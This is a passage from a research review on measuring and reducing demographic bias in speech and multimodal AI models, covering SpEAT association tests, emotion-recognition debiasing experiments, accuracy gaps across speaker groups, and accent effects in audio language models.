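Text researchers had already had a similar dispute. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made word embeddings more or less biased and measured whether bias in finished systems changed with them. The systems either worked out which person a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech in English or Spanish. They found no correlation that held across tasks, languages and types of embedding. The clearest positive correlation was moderate and appeared in the pronoun task with one of the two embedding methods. That task was also the closest match to the word test, because both involve stereotypes about careers.

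Slaughter and colleagues read this as support for their choice of task, since a link seems more likely when the bias measured is similar at both levels. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, tested that idea more directly by building the upstream word lists from the downstream datasets. They found moderate to high correlations with some downstream measures and little or none with others, so matching the two biases apparently helps but doesn't guarantee a link.

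Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, retrained RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, to guess people's occupations from online biographies and to flag toxic comments. Bias in the pre-trained model correlated with bias in the retrained models, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across the identity terms in comments. But reducing the bias before retraining barely changed the bias afterward. However strongly they debiased the pre-trained model, the retrained one was still about 1.3 times as likely to classify a surgeon correctly from a biography that used "he" as from one that used "she". In a regression, bias in the retraining data explained most of the correlation.

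This calls for caution about the speech result, because a correlation can arise when the same cultural patterns appear in both sets of training data. The 2023 speech experiment didn't alter the upstream models, so it can't show that reducing their bias would reduce bias in emotion recognition. The comparison has two limits. First, Steed and colleagues retrained the language model itself, which gives task data more chance to overwrite what the model had learned, while the speech models stayed fixed. Second, pre-training still mattered in their results, since balancing the task data had little effect on the pre-trained model's bias.

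By 2026, researchers working on text increasingly treated bias as a set of measurements that depend on context, according to the literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026).

### Reducing the gender gap

In 2023 Slaughter and colleagues knew of no technical method for reducing implicit bias in pre-trained speech models. They listed methods from work on text and images that might carry over, including rebalancing the training data and adversarial training, in which a model learns to ignore demographic information while learning its task. Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *EMO-Debias*, tested 13 methods for reducing gender gaps in emotion recognition, including versions of these two. They used embeddings from two pre-trained models, WavLM and XLSR, and two English datasets, MSP-Podcast and CREMA-D.

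They first made the training data increasingly unbalanced, so that some emotions came mostly from men and others mostly from women, and left the test data unchanged. Their main measure was the gap between men and women in hit rate, the share of an emotion's recordings that the classifier correctly identifies. As the imbalance rose from 1:1 to 1:40, the gap with WavLM grew from 0.08 to 0.21 on the podcasts and from 0.10 to 0.31 on the acted speech. This is stronger evidence than the correlations in *Emo-bias*, because the researchers changed the training data themselves and hit rates don't depend on how common an emotion is in the test set. The source of the gap that remained with balanced data is unknown.

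The next table gives results for WavLM at an imbalance of 1:20, with the podcast figure before the acted one. The "label gap" is the difference between women and men in how often the classifier assigns them an emotion, regardless of the correct answer.

| Method | Hit-rate gap | Label gap | F1, averaged over emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 / 0.28 | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.43 / 0.65 |
| Give under-represented recordings more weight | 0.08 / 0.17 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.37 / 0.65 |
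| Discard recordings until the genders balance | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.60 |
| Focus training on the worst-served group (GADRO) | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.42 / 0.62 |
| Adversarial training | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.39 / 0.64 |
| Best trade-off without gender labels (LVR) | 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.43 / 0.64 |

Reweighting the recordings more than halved the hit-rate gap on the podcasts without changing the pre-trained model. Lin and colleagues recommend it partly because F1 stays comparable, although the drop from 0.43 to 0.37 on the podcasts is not trivial. Methods that didn't use gender labels left larger gaps, which is a practical problem because many datasets don't record the speaker's gender.

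Adversarial training greatly reduced the label gap but more than doubled the hit-rate gap. The label gap resembles what the 2023 study measured, a difference in predictions regardless of whether they are correct. The hit-rate gap is a difference in accuracy, like the one in *Emo-bias*. Since the two gaps moved in opposite directions within one system, the 2023 and 2024 findings may conflict less than they seem to.

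In *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026) report signs of gender bias in both HuBERT and WavLM after retraining them on CREMA-D.

Slaughter and colleagues also raise objections to emotion recognition that closing these gaps would not answer. At best, it captures the emotion that a speaker conveys or a listener perceives, though developers may present it as a way to detect what the speaker feels. Even an accurate system could enforce norms about how people should express emotion, help someone manipulate them, or erode their privacy. The researchers also caution that someone could use a bias test like SpEAT to find a biased model and deploy it on purpose.

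## What later studies say about the test and about newer speech models, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 experiments couldn't show whether the models had learned an association or whether some voices simply share acoustic features with pleasant or unpleasant speech. In 2024, *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*, from the group behind *Emo-bias*, compared SpEAT results for ten self-supervised models with results for four plain acoustic descriptions of the same recordings.

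### Learned embeddings and plain acoustic features

Acoustic descriptions follow fixed formulas and involve no training. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) breaks each moment of sound into frequencies, and a spectrogram shows how strong each frequency is. A mel spectrogram regroups the frequencies to approximate how people hear, and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) condense the mel spectrogram into a few numbers per moment. The SpEAT formulas can use the numbers from any of the four in place of embeddings.

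The target speech came from the Speech Accent Archive, with 55 to 60 recordings per group. In the table, a positive *d* means a bias in favour of U.S. speakers over Korean ones, the young over the old, and women over men.

| Representation | Accent | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT base | 0.68 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 0.21 | 0.51 | 1.21 |
| wav2vec 2.0 small | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
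| MelHuBERT base | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| STFT | −0.07 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Spectrogram | −0.12 | −0.32 | 0.17 |
| Mel spectrogram | −0.07 | −0.32 | 0.03 |
| MFCC | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.50 |

The result is clearest for accent, where all ten models scored between 0.21 and 0.69 and no acoustic description scored above 0.13. For gender, nine of the ten scored higher than the MFCCs, but the MFCCs reached 0.50 without any training. For age, eight of the ten scored higher than the STFT, one by only 0.01. Slaughter and colleagues had estimated a standard error of about 0.12 for groups of this size, so the narrower gaps are weak evidence of a difference.

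The 2024 team concludes that the models amplify social bias. That seems right for accent, but amplification doesn't identify the cause. If slow, flat delivery makes speech sound unpleasant, a model that represents delivery more distinctly than a spectrogram does would get a higher *d* even if it had never learned that certain speakers tend to sound unhappy. The acoustic baseline is also unstable. For age, the STFT and the spectrogram give opposite signs, although a spectrogram is a simplified STFT, so the size of the "amplification" depends heavily on which acoustic representation one picks.

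The team also tracked the scores during pre-training. The scores settled at positive values within roughly the first 30,000 to 60,000 of about 400,000 training steps and tended to be higher in the later stages, which suggests that training contributes to them. But MelHuBERT, a simplified HuBERT that takes mel spectrograms as input, scored well above the other models before any training, so a network's design and input can produce a score by themselves.

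All ten models learned from the same 960 hours of audiobooks, so differences in training data can't explain why their gender scores ranged from 0.07 to 1.33. Size doesn't explain it well either. The large version of wav2vec 2.0 scored higher than the base version on accent (0.69 against 0.21) but lower on gender (0.58 against 1.21). The shape of the network may matter more. The team trained pairs of models with nearly equal numbers of parameters, one with three wide layers and one with twelve narrow ones, and the wide model scored lower in eight of nine comparisons. Some of those differences are tiny, and with one score per model it's hard to know how much retraining the same network would change the result.

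Compressing the models had mixed effects on their bias scores. One method, pruning, removes the parts of a network with the smallest weights, and another, distillation, trains a smaller network to imitate the original. Pruning rows from the feed-forward layers lowered all three scores for wav2vec 2.0. For MelHuBERT, it lowered the gender score but pushed the accent and age scores below zero, which means those biases reversed. Distillation generally raised the gender score and lowered the age score. The heaviest row pruning also roughly tripled wav2vec 2.0's error rate in recognising speech sounds, from 5.7% to 17.3%. A lower SpEAT score is a poor reason to accept that loss, because *Emo-bias* found a weak link between SpEAT and gender gaps in accuracy.

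### Whether cosine similarity tracks valence

SpEAT assumes that the cosine similarity between recordings reflects their valence, at least on average. In *The False Resonance*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related assumption, that cosine similarity shows whether a generated recording conveys the same emotion as a reference recording. Developers of synthetic speech often use it for this purpose.

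Each trial of their valence test compared a reference recording with two others, one with exactly the same valence rating and one whose rating differed by at least one point on a five-point scale. Across four datasets, the matching recording was closer to the reference in 52% to 56% of trials with HuBERT embeddings and 51% to 53% with wav2vec 2.0 embeddings. Guessing would give 50%.

Speaker and wording had a much stronger effect. In another test, the recording with the wrong emotion came from the same speaker as the reference, while the one with the right emotion came from a different speaker. On the MSP-Improv dataset, accuracy fell to 32% for HuBERT and 31% for wav2vec 2.0. When the wrong recording shared the reference's words instead, accuracy was 35% and 45%, respectively. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a trained emotion classifier can learn to suppress such irrelevant features, which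 raw cosine similarity cannot do.

The team didn't run SpEAT, so this bears on it only by inference. They cite the 2024 acoustic comparison, which two of them co-wrote, as one example of the similarity measure's spread. The two methods differ in ways that mostly favour SpEAT. Tsai and colleagues used only each model's last layer, while SpEAT sums all the layers. They also subtracted the dataset's average embedding from every recording, because without this correction the similarities between recordings can all be close to 1. SpEAT doesn't do this, but it subtracts one average similarity from another, which cancels most of what all the recordings share.

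The largest difference is that they judged individual comparisons, while SpEAT averages over groups. If random noise is what makes a single comparison right only 53% of the time, the average of 60 independent comparisons would point the right way about 72% of the time:

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{60}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.53)\right)\approx0.72$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. SpEAT makes thousands of comparisons, so a weak valence signal could well still be detectable, even though the comparisons are far from independent.

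SpEAT's design also removes some of the interference from speakers, because the same six actors supply the pleasant and unpleasant clips. When Tsai and colleagues held both speaker and wording constant, accuracy rose to 71% for both models on CREMA-D but stayed just below 50% on MSP-Improv. In CREMA-D, actors read fixed sentences in different emotions, much as they do in the Morgan set.

Averaging can't remove a consistent acoustic difference between the pleasant and unpleasant clips. If the pleasant clips are higher-pitched, for example, a group with higher voices could score as more pleasant regardless of what its speech conveys. One could check this directly by calculating *s* for emotional recordings from other speakers and seeing whether it rises with listeners' valence ratings.

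### Training data in models of images and text

The best support for the idea that models absorb bias from co-occurrence in their training data comes from a study of 131 image-and-caption models. Ghate and colleagues, including Slaughter and Caliskan, wrote it under the same NIST grant. Some of the tests used only images or only text, and others mixed the two. Of the 3,406 results, 79% were in the same direction as human biases, close to the 82% for speech.

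They then fitted a regression that predicted *d* from the training dataset, architecture, number of parameters and amount of data. They used CC12M, whose makers had replaced people's names with a generic "person" label, as the reference dataset. Compared with CC12M, eight other families of datasets were associated with significantly higher scores, by 0.31 to 0.61. The increase was largest for a dataset that a neural network had filtered for quality. Architecture, model size and the amount of data had no significant effect.

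The regression includes tests that compare flowers with insects and instruments with weapons, as well as tests of social groups. Scores on the non-human tests correlated with the models' performance on 35 image tasks at 0.44 to 0.82, while most of the correlations for race and age were not significant. Part of what well-filtered data adds may therefore be a better representation of what people find pleasant, rather than social bias. The image results also don't always match the human pattern. In the image-only tests, older people came out as more pleasant than younger ones.

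None of this tests whether training data explains bias in speech models. The ten speech models of 2024 suggest that training data may matter relatively less for speech, since their biases varied widely although they were trained on the same data. Ten models are too few to set against 131, but the finding that architecture hardly matters shouldn't be applied to speech without a similar study.

### Unequal accuracy

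The associations that SpEAT measures can occur in a model without differences in accuracy between groups, and vice versa. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, looked for where these differences in accuracy arise inside eight speech models. They mention the 2023 SpEAT paper only in a footnote, as touching on their question "tangentially".

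They trained a single linear layer, called a probe, on the frozen embeddings from each layer of each model. Some probes transcribed speech and others identified the speaker. A probe this simple can add little bias of its own, so unequal errors mostly reflect the embeddings. Their main dataset had 1,038 speakers.

From the first layers, transcription was worse for children and non-native speakers, and speaker identification was worse for children and women. In deeper layers, transcription improved overall, but the gaps between groups widened. This may be partly because early layers transcribe everyone so badly that there is little room for large gaps. Retraining the models for transcription lowered the overall error but hardly changed the gaps, even with a method meant to make the models fairer.

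In this study, the models performed best on speakers aged 42 and over in both tasks, whereas 15 of 16 models in the 2023 SpEAT results showed a bias towards younger speakers. The age bands differ, so the comparison is loose, but a developer who used the SpEAT score to predict accuracy would probably have been wrong.

A model pre-trained only on French showed the same gap for non-native speakers of English, though it could not have learned that native English is the norm. Herron and colleagues infer that some speech is harder to model whatever the training data.

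A follow-up by Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition*, offers a likely reason. It distinguishes two ways embeddings of single speech sounds could go wrong for a group. They could be systematically displaced, or they could be centered in the right place but more scattered. If displacement were the main problem, training a probe only on the disadvantaged group should help that group. It did for some groups, layers and sounds, but the same groups nearly always still did worst. Groups with more scattered embeddings also had lower accuracy. The team concludes that both problems exist and that scatter is probably the greater one.

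This affects how to interpret SpEAT, though that study didn't discuss the connection. The numerator of *d* is a difference between averages, so it can reflect a systematic displacement. Random scatter mostly cancels out in the averages and enlarges the denominator, which makes *d* smaller. If scatter is the main cause of unequal recognition, a SpEAT-style score is badly suited to detecting it.

#### Steering the embeddings

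In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tested whether a speech model can be made fairer by finding the direction in its embeddings that separates two groups and shifting the disadvantaged group's recordings along it. They used versions of Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Probes predicted a speaker's recorded sex from the embeddings very well, and accent and age less well but above chance. The team then added a fixed vector at one layer and measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong.

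They reran 22 of the more informative settings, mostly ones that had looked promising. Nine showed a clear improvement for the disadvantaged group, but none reduced its error by as much as 0.7 percentage points. In the best result, for Spanish speakers of English with HuBERT, the error fell from 11.96% to 11.27%. That closed about 8% of the gap with native speakers, and it is based on 36 recordings.

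Bourrel and colleagues found it much easier to change a probe's output than to change the transcription. In one wav2vec 2.0 setting, the share of men's recordings that a probe classified as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87%, while the word error rate went up slightly. They also had to know each speaker's group to decide whom to steer, which would be a serious obstacle in a real product. Their experiments concern transcription, not valence, but trying to make a model fairer by lowering its SpEAT score raises the same problem, because the score can change without a change in the system's behaviour.

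### Unequal judgement

Audio language models take speech directly as input and reply in words, so they can treat speakers differently in ways that embedding scores and error rates don't measure. A system might recognize two people's words equally well and still give one of them worse advice or a lower mark.

The results depend heavily on the task. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, gave nine models multiple-choice questions spoken by synthetic voices in English, Chinese and Korean. The voice's gender and accent made little difference. With the answer options in their original order, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 80% and 82% on the English questions for every combination of gender and American, British or Indian accent. Reversing the options lowered its accuracy by up to 6.75 points, depending on the language and voice.

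Questions with one right answer leave little room for stereotypes. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, instead asked 12 models for open-ended replies to recordings of real people. The models suggested hobbies, wrote a story about an imaginary person, profiled a shopper, cast an actor or reviewed a job candidate. Another model reduced the replies to attributes such as occupation, and the team compared how often each attribute value *v* appeared for each group. For women and men the measure comes down to:

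$$\text{score}=100\times\frac12\sum_v\left|P_{\text{women}}(v)-P_{\text{men}}(v)\right|$$

The score equals 0 when both groups get the same mix of answers and 100 when the answers never overlap. Average gender scores ranged from 1.9 for reviews of job candidates to 14.0 for hobby advice. The highest single score, 46, came from the model DeSTA on hobby advice. For two groups, a score of 46 leaves an overlap of 54%, so the paper overstates the difference when it describes the distributions as barely overlapping.

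Gender differences were significant in 53 of 60 combinations of model and task. Accent differences, tested on 406 non-native speakers from the Speech Accent Archive, were significant in 19 of 60. DeSTA's stories more often featured nurses and waitresses when the speaker was a woman, and mechanics and jazz musicians when the speaker was a man. Lin and colleagues count any such difference as bias. This broad definition covers stereotypes, such as associating women with waitressing, as well as what may just be reasonable guesses, such as sending a male shopper to menswear.

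The low scores for candidate reviews may be reassuring, but four models scored exactly 0.00 for accent on that task, which suggests that they gave nearly everyone the same stock assessment. Sorting replies into categories could also hide small differences in tone or marks.

Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, studied the quality of advice. They used voice cloning to ask the same 40 questions, with and without hesitations, in 12 voices, a man's and a woman's for each of six English accents. Three models produced 2,880 answers. When another AI model rated the answers one at a time for helpfulness, accent had no significant overall effect (*p* = 0.33). When it compared answers in pairs, those given to Eastern European voices won 142 times and lost 192. Eighteen human judges, who didn't know which voice had prompted which answer, also ranked the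 answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly below those to American voices.

Two of the three models transcribed the Eastern European voices at least as accurately as any others, with a word error rate of 5.8%, so mishearing doesn't explain any shortfall in those models' answers. Whether it does for the third model is less clear, because that model often answered the question instead of transcribing it. The third model also had the widest gap in helpfulness between accents. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used only one voice for each accent and gender, so they can't separate the effect of an accent from that of an individual voice or a flaw in the cloning.

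*Accent bias*, a GeekWire news report by Schlosser (2026), describes a University of Washington study of interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, although everyone read the same script.

Because the script was the same, the content of the answers can't explain the lower scores. Pronunciation might, and an examiner may legitimately grade it in a test of spoken English. Grading it is much harder to justify in a job interview, unless the job itself depends on a particular way of speaking. The result also seems to conflict with the low scores for candidate reviews in *VIBE*, but both can be right if a model writes much the same review for everyone while giving some accents lower marks.
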